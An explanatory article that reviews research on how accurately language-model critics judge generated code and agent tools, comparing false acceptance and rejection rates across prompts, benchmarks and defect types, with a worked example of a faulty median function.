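# How reliably critic models screen machine-generated code and tools before use

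## What a critic is, what it sees and how its errors are counted

A critic is a language model that judges whether code does what it should, given the code itself or only a description of it. The code usually comes from another language model, the generator. Screening means deciding whether to accept or reject code before it is used, based on a critic's verdict or some other check. The main alternative to a critic is an executable check, a program (most often a unit test) that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test shows what the code did on that input, while a critic that only reads has to work out what the code would do and can get this wrong. Papers also call critics "judges", "reviewers" or "verifier models", and some call a test a "verifier" too.

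### How models come to write tools, and why anyone checks them

In the simplest case, a programmer asks a model for a function and pastes the answer into a program. Models can also write tools for agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, and a tool is a function, with a name, a description and declared inputs, that the agent can call as one of those actions. People wrote the first tools by hand, but in 2023 researchers began to have models write them. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes several early systems, including LATM, in which one model makes tools and another uses them, and CRAFT, which turns GPT-4's solutions to particular tasks into reusable snippets. Another survey, *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), describes a process in which the model proposes a tool from three training examples, checks it with unit tests, and wraps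 it with documentation and usage examples.

Later systems do this in bulk. In *ToolLibGen* (2025), a model abstracts functions from a question and its worked solution. A model then sorts the functions into clusters, and a "code agent" rewrites each cluster as one Python library. A "reviewing agent" checks the library and sends it back for revision until it passes or the rounds run out. A library passes when the reviewing agent judges that it covers everything the original functions did. Coverage doesn't guarantee correctness, since a library can include every function it should and still have an error in one of them.

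An agent's tool library is the collection of tools it keeps for later tasks. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers on such libraries, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. Li calls the items in these libraries "skills", a term that also covers written instructions and trained model components. Li uses "tool" only for functions that someone outside the agent supplies, so the same Python function can be either a skill or a tool.

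Reuse is the main reason to check generated code. A faulty one-off script spoils one task, but a faulty library tool can spoil every later task that calls it, and the agent that calls it may never look at the code. *Tulip Agent* (2024), a design for agents with large libraries, gives the model a tool's name, its description and the names, types and descriptions of its inputs. Its search for candidate tools compares the task with function names and docstrings (text inside each function describing what it is meant to do), so the function body plays no part in the choice. Admission to the library may therefore be the last point at which anything reads the code. Li treats it as the most important boundary in the whole process because a model can easily produce plausible candidates, and the library improves only if something filters them. Security is another reason to check. The specification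 of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, classes tools as arbitrary code execution and requires applications to get the user's explicit consent before calling one.

One reason to use a model as the checker is that tests have to be written, and unknown code has to be run in an environment where it can do no harm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark for models that judge code, study judging without execution because managing those environments and running many candidate solutions limits how far execution-based judging scales. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, point out that many real reviews have no comprehensive tests or formal specification, only the code and a requirement in ordinary language. According to Li, execution checks are precise but narrow, while critics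 cover more kinds of defect, but their standards can drift and a candidate can satisfy the wording of the criteria without being any good.

### What a critic may be shown

A critic's approval can mean different things depending on what the critic saw. The signature gives the function's name, its parameters and sometimes their types. The docstring gives its purpose. A tool usually also has a schema, a machine-readable declaration of its inputs and sometimes its output. Self-claims are the generator's statements about its own code, such as "tested" or "handles empty input". The body is the code itself, sometimes accompanied by test results.

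Many critics get only some of these inputs. A tool definition under the Model Context Protocol has a name, a description and an input schema, with an optional output schema and optional "annotations" about the tool's behaviour. It does not include the source code, so a critic that works from the definition is judging only a description of the tool. The annotations are the provider's own claims in a fixed format, and client software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In Jin and Chen's experiments, the critics had the requirement and the full code but no test results.

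### One function, four levels of evidence

A small example shows what each kind of material is worth. Suppose a generator submits this function for a tool library:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    # tested on [3, 1, 2]
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(values) // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down and Python counts positions from zero. For [3, 1, 2], the sorted list is [1, 2, 3] and the position is 1, so the function correctly returns 2. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the position is 2, so it returns 3. The correct answer is 2.5, because the median of an even-length list is the mean of its two middle elements.

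| Evidence | What it yields for `median` | Can it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Description and claims alone | A promise of the median and a report of one test | No |
| Reading the body | The expression `len(values) // 2` | Yes, if the critic works through an even-length list |
| Running the code on the author's own inputs | [3, 1, 2] returns 2 | No |
| Running the code on held-out inputs | [1, 2, 3, 4] returns 3 | Yes, if some list has an even length and two different middle values |

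The description cannot give the fault away, because a correct function would carry the same description. A careful critic might notice that the one reported test uses an odd number of elements. That is a fair reason to ask for more evidence, though it hardly counts as a sign of a defect, since the author of a correct function could have tested just as little. Self-claims can also be plainly false. In a sample conversation in *Safurai 001* (2023), a paper on a coding model of that name, the model writes a median function and adds a comment giving 15.0 as its output for [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. The median of that list is 8. (The mean of the fourth and fifth values in order is 15; the median needs the third and fourth.)

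A critic that sees both the function body and the docstring has the information it needs to find the defect. It still has to think of an even-length list and work out the result, because the function looks right and is correct for odd-length lists. Models differ widely in how often they manage this. The critic needs the docstring because the defect is a mismatch between the description and what the code does. Python's `statistics` module includes a function called `median_high`, which returns the larger of the two middle values when the count is even. The faulty `median` does the same, so its code would be correct if the docstring described the high median.

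Running the author's own test settles whether the self-claim is true, but it can't reveal a fault that the test's input doesn't trigger. The fault here never occurs on a list of odd length, so [3, 1, 2] will always pass. The expected value also has to come from the description. If the Safurai model's code returned 15.0, a test built from its comment would pass whether or not that was the correct answer. *LLM4EFFI* (2025), a method for making generated code faster and more correct, uses the description in this way. Its prompt gives a model the docstring and an input and asks for a one-line test. The prompt's worked example asserts that `find_the_median([1, 3, 2, 5])` equals 2.5, and the faulty function fails this test because it returns 3.

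A held-out test uses inputs that the generator never saw. Such tests can expose the fault, but only if they include an even-length list whose two middle values differ. The list [1, 2, 2, 3] passes because both middle values are 2. If half of all possible inputs expose a fault, five inputs drawn independently will all miss it 1 time in 32. If only one input in a hundred exposes it, all five will miss it about 95 times in 100. Reading the code has an advantage when so few inputs expose a fault, because a critic that understands what `len(values) // 2` does can judge every even-length list at once.

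*Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reads code without running it, used in Google's coding agent Jules. A user sets a task and Jules writes a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. The critic reads the patch and its description in a single pass and gives an overall judgement. It flags problems but doesn't fix them. Jules revises the patch, and the critic can read it again, until no flags remain. The first version did not use outside tools such as a code interpreter, which the post lists as a future step. One of the post's sample flags, "Output matches expected cases but fails on unseen inputs", would fit `median` exactly. A critic that doesn't run code has to infer such a failure from the text.

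The loop gives a fault that survives revision several chances to pass the critic. If the critic missed such a fault 10% of the time, independently on each reading, the fault would pass within five rounds about 41% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because real readings are unlikely to be independent. The post is a product announcement and gives no error rates. Google has since added another critic, which reviews Jules's plans before any code runs when no human will approve them. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many bad plans the critic passed or how many good ones it sent back.

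### Counting the errors

Those are the two errors a critic can make, and they need to be counted separately. The table compares the critic's verdicts with the truth for 100 submitted functions. The numbers are invented.

| | Code is correct | Code is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | Right acceptance (72) | False acceptance (4) |
| Critic rejects | False rejection (8) | Right rejection (16) |

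The false acceptance rate is the share of defective code that the critic accepts, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct code that it rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Letting the faulty `median` into the library is a false acceptance, and rejecting a version that averages the two middle values would be a false rejection. The two rates need to be read together, because a critic that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero. Some critics return a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a verdict. Whether a critic's stated confidence can be trusted is a separate question.

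The base rate, which is the share of submitted code that is correct before any screening, strongly affects how useful a given critic is. It is 80% in the table. If the same critic, with the same two error rates, screens 100 functions of which only 20 are correct, it will accept 18 correct ones and 16 defective ones, so nearly half of what enters the library is faulty. Overall accuracy hides this effect, because at a base rate of 80% a critic that accepts everything is right 80% of the time.

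Benchmarks often set the base rate by design. Jin and Chen pair a correct and a buggy implementation for each of more than 700 tasks, so half of their code is correct, whatever the proportion in practice. The two error rates can still apply at a different base rate, but only if the defects are similar, and defects differ between benchmarks. Much of Jin and Chen's buggy code contains faults deliberately inserted into working programs. Jiang and colleagues instead collect wrong answers that strong models produced on their own, whose errors they describe as often subtle.

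The error counts also depend on how each function is labelled correct or faulty. Jiang and colleagues label a solution correct if it passes every unit test that comes with the problem, which is a common choice, but it makes the labels only as good as the tests. If a benchmark tested `median` only on odd-length lists, the faulty function would be labelled correct, and a critic's rejection of it would be counted as an error even if the critic had spotted the fault. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few apparent false rejections in which the model had correctly rejected faulty code that passed the benchmark's tests. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found a similar problem in larger projects. The study replaced human changes to open-source software with generated ones, reran the projects' own test suites, and then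 inspected 212 changes by hand, finding that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

The term "false positive" means different things in different papers. For Jin and Chen, a positive verdict means the code meets the requirement, so a false positive is buggy code that the critic accepted. In bug detection, a positive finding is a bug, so a false positive is the opposite error, a false alarm about correct code. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a model writes a post-condition, a formal statement of what a correct output must satisfy, and a false positive is a single wrong output that satisfies the post-condition. That rate is a share of test cases, not programs, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. The following sections therefore give error rates as false acceptance or false rejection rates, whatever the original paper called them.

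## How often models judge code correctly by reading it

In studies of critics that read code without running it, researchers give a model a description and a program, ask whether the program does what the description says, and compare the verdict with an existing label. The results vary widely. GPT-4o rejected 88% of the correct programs in one experiment, while Claude 4.5 Opus rejected fewer than 2% in another. Some of that gap is a real difference between the models, but much of it comes from the prompt, the kind of defect and the way the researchers chose their code. All of the code consists of short functions or small pieces of source files, none of them from an agent's tool library, so the rates may not carry over to tools.

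### How the prompt shifts the errors

Jin and Chen give the fullest account of how much the prompt matters. They took their tasks from three standard collections of short Python problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The correct programs are the collections' own reference solutions. The buggy HumanEval programs come from an existing set of solutions with a bug inserted into each. For MBPP, they joined the buggy opening of a program from another set to the rest of the reference solution. QuixBugs supplies a buggy and a corrected version of each algorithm. Typical bugs are a missing step, a wrong operator or a wrong value.

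Five models judged each program under three prompts. The plain prompt was "Does the code meet the requirement?" and allowed only a yes or no. The second required the same verdict followed by a short explanation. The third required a verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation citing particular lines, plus corrected code. The table gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, on HumanEval's 164 tasks.

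| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 58.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

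With the plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 of the 164 buggy programs and rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 120 of the correct ones. On MBPP, the same change raised its false rejection rate from 35.9% to 87.9%. Because it also rejected almost all of the buggy programs, its rejections carried very little information about whether a program was correct.

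The other models' error rates changed less, and not always in the same direction. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation doubled its false acceptance rate on HumanEval and slightly lowered its false rejection rate. On QuixBugs, the longest prompt raised Llama's false rejection rate from 52.5% to 77.5%, and its false acceptance rate also rose slightly, from 27.5% to 30.0%. So a longer prompt often makes a critic stricter, but it doesn't reliably make it better at telling good code from bad.

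Asking for reasons makes a model worse at recognising correct code, probably partly because of the order of the steps. The model gives its verdict first, so only the request for an explanation can affect the verdict, not the explanation itself. In the third prompt, the steps after the verdict also apply only if the answer is no, which may suggest that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen warn that a prompt can implicitly signal different review criteria.

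### Why critics reject correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the description. Rejecting a correct `median` function because it doesn't round its answer would be an example. Imaginary boundary errors, such as a claim that `<` should be `<=`, made up 13%, and misreadings of the description 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Asking the model for a specific input that makes the code fail would expose many of these false claims.

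*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a manual inspection of cases in which eight models rejected correct code. In a third of these cases, the model commented on statements that were not in the function or said a feature was missing when it was there. In another 19%, it misunderstood a statement in the code.

Sometimes the explanation and the verdict disagree. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own answers included 61 contradictions, and in 93% of these it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147 contradictions, and 88% of them went the other way, accepting the code while describing a defect in it. A pipeline that keeps only the yes or no throws this information away. (The check is itself a model's judgement, so the counts are approximate.)

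Models can also correctly reject buggy code but misdiagnose the bug. When they rightly rejected buggy code, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, in over 90% of cases, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark. The bug-type figures may understate how well the models diagnosed bugs. In one of the paper's examples, a digit-counting loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave the right correction, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic, while the dataset calls it a wrong value.

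As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running the code. Their "fix-guided verification filter" applies when a critic rejects a program and offers a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests GPT-4o wrote from the description. If the original passes and the correction either behaves identically or fails, the filter overturns the rejection. If the original fails and the correction passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and has the critic judge again, up to twice.

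Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, anyone who has the benchmark's tests could run them on the original program instead of using a critic. Without the benchmark's tests, the filter would depend entirely on tests written by a model. These model-written tests probably cause some of the remaining false rejections, since the reference solutions should pass the benchmark's tests.

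The unfiltered rates in this second experiment differ considerably from those in the first. With the longest prompt on HumanEval, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%. So differences of a few points between models or prompts probably mean little.

### Inserted faults and natural ones

Code with a generator's own mistakes seems much harder to judge than code with inserted faults. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* tested models as judges on CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. Eight models wrote solutions, then judged those solutions and the human-written references, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The reported rates come from a prompt that asked the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no.

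GPT-4-turbo, the best critic of the eight, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 2% to 4% of the buggy programs from HumanEval and MBPP.

The CoderEval researchers then inserted faults themselves. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and used a tool that makes small changes to code to produce a buggy version of each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the altered Python functions, although it had accepted 35% of the natural errors in Python. One likely reason is that a random change conflicts with the code around it, whereas code based on a misreading of the task is consistent with that misreading, so nothing in it looks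 out of place.

Part of that success may come from a general tendency to reject code, though. The researchers also rewrote each function without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of these harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, even though it had accepted the originals. The rewriting may not explain all of these rejections, because the researchers had picked functions that the models accepted once, and the models might have rejected some of the same functions on a second reading.

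Researchers inspected false acceptances by hand and found that the model had missed wrong behaviour in 37% of cases, such as the absence of a check for null values that the description asked for. In 32%, a correct solution needed other code in the project that the model had no information about. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 27%. Missing context can't be the main problem, because the researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they repeated their analysis on the 138 tasks that need nothing outside the standard library.

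The study also compared verdicts on human and generated code. Its bias figures imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java references, all of which pass their tests. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, so it must have rejected correct model-written code considerably less often than the human references. The study suggests that human code looks less natural to a model. Another explanation is that the references cover every task, including the hard ones, while correct generated code exists only for tasks that some model could solve.

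*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), by three of the same researchers, tested newer models on 5,641 Java functions that five small models had written for 145 tasks. About 70% of the functions were wrong. The prompt gave the description, signature and code, and asked for only a 0 or a 1. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 23% of the incorrect functions and rejected 16% of the correct ones. It did much better than GPT-4-turbo had, but it also judged different code. Most of the tasks came from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and generators with under 5 billion parameters may make cruder mistakes than large ones.

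Crupi and colleagues mainly studied whether small models can learn to be critics. Without training, even the best of them, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, accepted 36% of incorrect functions and rejected 22% of correct ones. After training on 19,484 labelled functions, Llama 3.2 3B's false acceptance rate fell from 48% to 8% and Gemma 3 4B's from 78% to 15%, but false rejections rose for every model. A stricter prompt produces the same kind of trade-off. Roughly 70% of the training examples were incorrect functions, which may have taught the models to expect a fault.

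Beyond that trade, the training improved Qwen's overall agreement with the test results. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.57, slightly above GPT-4.1-mini's 0.54. Of the remaining false acceptances, 60% involved an error in the algorithm and 11% a missing null check.

### Names that do not exist

Code generators also import modules that don't exist and call functions by plausible but wrong names. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests whether critic models detect such errors. Each of its 1,951 samples is a source file from GitHub with a short gap. One version fills the gap with the original code. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has replaced a single import, function name, parameter or variable with an invented one. The team ran both versions to confirm that the original works and the altered one produces the expected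 error. Eight models then judged each version, reasoning before they answered 1 or 0.

| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 20.9% |

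Every critic in the table falsely accepts more often than it falsely rejects, the reverse of the result on HumanEval. The kind of defect explains this fairly well. One example in the paper imports `DeepClassifier` from `sklearn.neural`, a module that does not exist in the real library scikit-learn. Nothing in the file contradicts the import, so rejecting it requires knowledge of what the library contains. An undefined variable is easier to catch because the file is enough to show that the definition is missing. Claude 4.5 Opus judged both versions correctly for 98.1% of the undefined variables but only 83.4% of the imports. Erfanian and colleagues describe imports as the hardest category for every critic, but their table shows this for only five of the eight.

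These samples are harder than average because the team kept only those that had misled a panel of four models, for instance by getting at least one of them to accept the altered version. The panel consisted of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7, with no Claude models. GPT-5.2-Codex also appears in the table, so its score comes partly from samples that had already misled it. The selection may therefore count against OpenAI's models, and the order of the top few rows is weak evidence of how those models compare.

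Every altered file in the benchmark fails with an error when it runs, so running each file once catches all of these defects, while the best critic missed about 1 in 16. The sample was built so that every defect would cause an error. In ordinary code, tests can miss a call to a nonexistent function if it sits in a branch they never reach.

### Plausible code and the wrong question

A critic can also go wrong because its prompt asks for something other than correctness. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had nine models complete 1,800 pieces of code in six languages and measured how often the results passed hidden tests. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each completion for relevance and helpfulness, giving a combined score out of 10.

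GPT-5.5 passed the tests most often (43.5%) but received an average rating of 6.11. Mistral Medium 3.5 received the highest rating, 9.22, with a pass rate of 32.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick received the second highest, 9.13, with a pass rate of 35.8%. Mistral's rating should be treated with some caution because its measured similarity to the C# reference solutions is exactly zero, which looks like missing output. On a sample of 450 completions, the ratings agreed fairly well with those of people who answered the same question (rank correlation 0.81), so the mismatch between ratings and pass rates comes at least partly from the question.

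These ratings aren't accept-or-reject verdicts, so they don't provide error rates. They do suggest that a model asked during screening whether a tool looks useful could favour fluent code that fails.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Telling a model to think step by step makes little difference by itself. The CoderEval study tested four prompts, two of which asked for reasoning before the verdict. Across the four prompts, GPT-4-turbo's kappa stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 for Java and between 0.05 and 0.11 for Python.

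A more structured procedure does better. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) splits the question of correctness into narrower checks and has the model work through many different sequences of them. It chooses which sequences to extend using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths and returns more often to the promising ones. A sequence earns a reward when its conclusion agrees with a simulated run of the program. For the simulation, GPT-4o writes inputs and expected outputs from the description, and the critic then predicts what the code would return by tracing it line by line, without running it. For the faulty `median`, this would mean tracing an even-length list by hand.

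On 100 competition-level problems from the APPS benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) went from 41% correct verdicts to 80%. In the paper's breakdown of the gain, a majority vote over the separate checks reached 54%, and tree search with a simpler reward reached 65%. Adding the simulated runs raised accuracy to 78%, and a better way of choosing checks raised it to 80%. Tracing the program on concrete inputs seems to help a lot, at least for a weak critic. GPT-4o on its own, judging only by test cases, reached 55%, so the stronger model's tests don't account for the whole result.

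The starting score was very low, since random guessing would average 50%. With 100 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini scored 75% and 78% without the extra components. Critics had less room to improve on easier problems. GPT-4o-mini rose from 65% to 76% on APPS, but only from 85% to 87% on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages.

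Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether the extra reasoning reduced false acceptances, false rejections or both. The critics in their main comparison could also consult a reference solution, which a critic screening new code wouldn't have. Without a reference solution, the method's accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.7% to 69.5% on HumanEval-X and stayed at 62% on APPS. The accuracy of CodeJudge, an older judging method, fell more with the same model, from 63.9% to 41.4% on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks.

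These results fit with the finding that explanations made GPT-4o's verdicts on HumanEval less accurate. GPT-4o gave its explanation after its verdict, whereas the model here reasons first, and much of its reasoning is working out what the code produces for particular inputs.

### When the labels are wrong

Faulty tests, and therefore wrong labels, are surprisingly common. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* checked the tests in CoderEval before using them. In 59 of the 460 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution failed the tests. In another 27, the tests accepted a function that had an empty body or only returned a fixed value such as `null`. The researchers dropped all 86 tasks, nearly a fifth of the benchmark.

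A test that fails correct code inflates a critic's measured false acceptance rate, and a test too weak to catch faulty code inflates its measured false rejection rate. Weak tests can have a large effect. Suppose a critic makes no mistakes and judges 100 programs, half of them faulty. If 5 of the faulty programs pass weak tests, the benchmark labels 55 programs correct. The critic rejects 5 of those 55, so its measured false rejection rate is 9% even though its true rate is zero.

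Running tests on empty functions exposes only the worst tests. Crupi and colleagues applied the same checks in their follow-up and also removed six tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. Erfanian and colleagues avoid most of the problem of bad tests by requiring each altered file to fail with a specific error. This limits them to a narrow range of defects, which excludes functions that return the wrong number without raising an error.

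Jin and Chen take the reference solution as correct by definition. They acknowledge that a description may allow more than one reading, so a critic can be marked wrong for choosing a different but reasonable one. This might help explain why, with the plain prompt, all five models rejected correct code more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. MBPP descriptions are typically a single sentence, while many HumanEval docstrings include worked examples that make the intended meaning clear. Label errors are a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o's 73% false rejection rate on HumanEval, since they would require most of the reference solutions in a widely used benchmark to be wrong.

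### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts some of the results side by side.

| Study | Code and defects | Critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | Short Python functions, inserted faults (HumanEval) | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* | Java functions from projects, natural errors | GPT-4-turbo | 50% | 28% |
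| *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* | Python functions from projects, natural errors | GPT-4-turbo | 35% | 54% |
| Crupi and colleagues | Java functions, natural errors of small models | GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 16% |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Source files, one invented name | GPT-4.1-mini | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Source files, one invented name | Claude 4.5 Opus | 6.2% | 1.8% |

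Code length doesn't explain the pattern, even though longer code ought to be harder to judge. According to Kumarappan and colleagues, HumanEval tasks average 11.5 lines and CoderEval's Java tasks 10.2, yet GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions. The files with invented names average 153 lines and have some of the lowest error rates. However, the critics judging those files had only one small gap to assess, and none of these studies varied only the length of the code.

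There is better evidence that the kind of defect affects critics' accuracy, because the CoderEval study tested the same critic on both natural and inserted errors and found a wide difference. The HumanEval results isolate the effect of the prompt about as well as such evidence can, since the same models judged the same code under different instructions.

Newer models are generally better critics, most clearly among OpenAI's small models on invented names. False acceptance fell from 28.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 19.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 15.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. False rejection also fell, from 20.9% to 13.1% and then 10.6%, so the newer models weren't just stricter or more lenient. But newer models aren't better on every test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet exactly matched the older GPT-4o on HumanEval with the plain prompt, and on MBPP it rejected 58.5% of correct programs, compared with 35.9% for GPT-4o.

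All of these critics are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates may well overstate how often a current model would make mistakes. The lowest rates come from a task that depends heavily on knowing what libraries contain. Claude 4.5 Opus missed 6% of the invented names in that task, but it could accept a `median` function that fails on lists of even length at a very different rate.

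## What docstrings, signatures and self-claims tell a critic

How much a docstring, signature or self-claim helps a critic depends on what the critic is trying to find out. The table applies three such questions to the faulty `median` function, which fails on some lists of even length.

| Question | For `median` | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description fit the task? | Does the agent need the median of one list of numbers? | The task, the docstring and the signature |
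| Does the code fit the description? | Does the function return the median of every list? | The body, or running the code |
| Are the author's claims true? | Did the author run [3, 1, 2] and get 2? | A log of the run, or a repeat of it |

A docstring and a signature can only show whether a function's description fits the task, not whether the code works. If the task needs a weighted median, a critic can reject `median(values)` from the signature because it has no parameter for the weights. Whether a function fits the task, whether it works and whether its claims about itself are true are independent questions. A function can do what its docstring promises and be useless for the task, and a broken function can carry a true comment about a test it passed.

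### Whether the description fits the task

Models can often spot a flawed description, but many don't mention the flaw unless asked. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, took 600 problems from HumanEval and an extended version of MBPP and damaged each in three ways. They added misleading text, deleted a random kind of detail (all the constants, for example), or deleted a condition that mattered to the solution. They then asked 15 models to write the code.

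Without a prompt to look for errors, the models reported the flaw in 12% (o4-mini) to 57% (DeepSeek-R1) of cases. When the prompt told them to check the description, they reported it in 46% (Llama 3 70B) to 81% (GPT-4.1). GPT-4.1 had reported only 23% without the instruction, so it could find most of the flaws but rarely did so unprompted.

The models in this experiment were generators, but the result suggests that a screening prompt should ask about the description separately. The rates cover only flawed descriptions, so they don't show how often the same instruction makes a model object to a sound one. False alarms would probably increase, since Jin and Chen found that more demanding prompts often made critics reject more correct code.

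### A critic that checks a tool's structure

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt of a critic built for tools. The paper uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train a small model to write tools and then use them. The model receives four questions with answers and writes a Python function and a matching schema. When it later uses a tool, it receives only the schema, so a vague schema can cause bad calls even if the code is right.

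The critic scores each tool during training. Its prompt tells it not to execute the code mentally, on the grounds that this is unreliable, and to judge what it can observe directly:

- It looks for visible problems such as unfinished branches, truncated code and hard-coded limits.
- It compares the code with sample questions from the task.
- It compares the parameter names, types and descriptions in the schema with the function's signature.
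- It considers whether a model that saw only the schema could call the tool correctly.

This procedure can catch a tidy, well-documented tool that doesn't fit its task. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the task includes a fifth-degree equation, but the submitted tool solves quadratic equations. It gets 1 out of 5 overall because a function with three coefficients can't handle the task. A tool with an awkward interface but a workable algorithm gets 3 for correctness and 2 overall.

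The same critic would probably pass the faulty `median`, because the schema would match the signature, the function is complete, and sorting the list is a sensible approach. The fault appears only when someone works out the position for an even-length list, which the prompt instructs the critic not to do. That instruction is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that tracing a program on concrete inputs helped a weak critic considerably. The risk is acceptable in Tam and colleagues' system because it also tries each tool on up to 16 held-out questions.

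Tam and colleagues also trained a version without the critic. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.6% on the kinds of task it had trained on, from 78.3% to 67.8% on new kinds, and from 40.4% to 18.3% on questions about large tables. On questions about images it stayed at 42.6%. The critic's scores seem to have helped training, but the trained model's accuracy gives little indication of how many faulty tools the critic would accept. In a separate run with a larger trained model, they replaced the external critic with the model's own judgement. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.9% on new kinds of task but fell from 28.7% to 16.3% on images, so it's unclear how good the critic needs to be.

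An earlier version of the system ran into trouble with a very simple requirement, that the function named in the schema should exist in the code. At the fifth training step every tool met it. At the sixth, 13.5% of attempts failed it. Tam and colleagues partly blame the critic, whose prompt rewarded descriptive names and code divided into helper functions but never mentioned this requirement. The scoring rule also only halved the score for a missing function. (The halving probably mattered less than the style preferences, since by their own account a structural check stopped these tools before the critic scored them.)

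They advise letting a program enforce any structural rule it can check exactly. A short script can compare the names in a schema with those in a signature more reliably than a critic can. The critic is better used to judge whether the parameter descriptions are clear and whether the approach covers the task, which a script can't do.

### When comments contradict the code

Models rely heavily on comments, even though a critic that has the function body could in principle ignore them. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models to predict what short Python programs would return for a given input. The benchmark has 800 questions about model-written programs and 479 about people's solutions to LeetCode problems. Lam and colleagues added false text to the programs, then ran them to confirm that the text hadn't changed their behavior.

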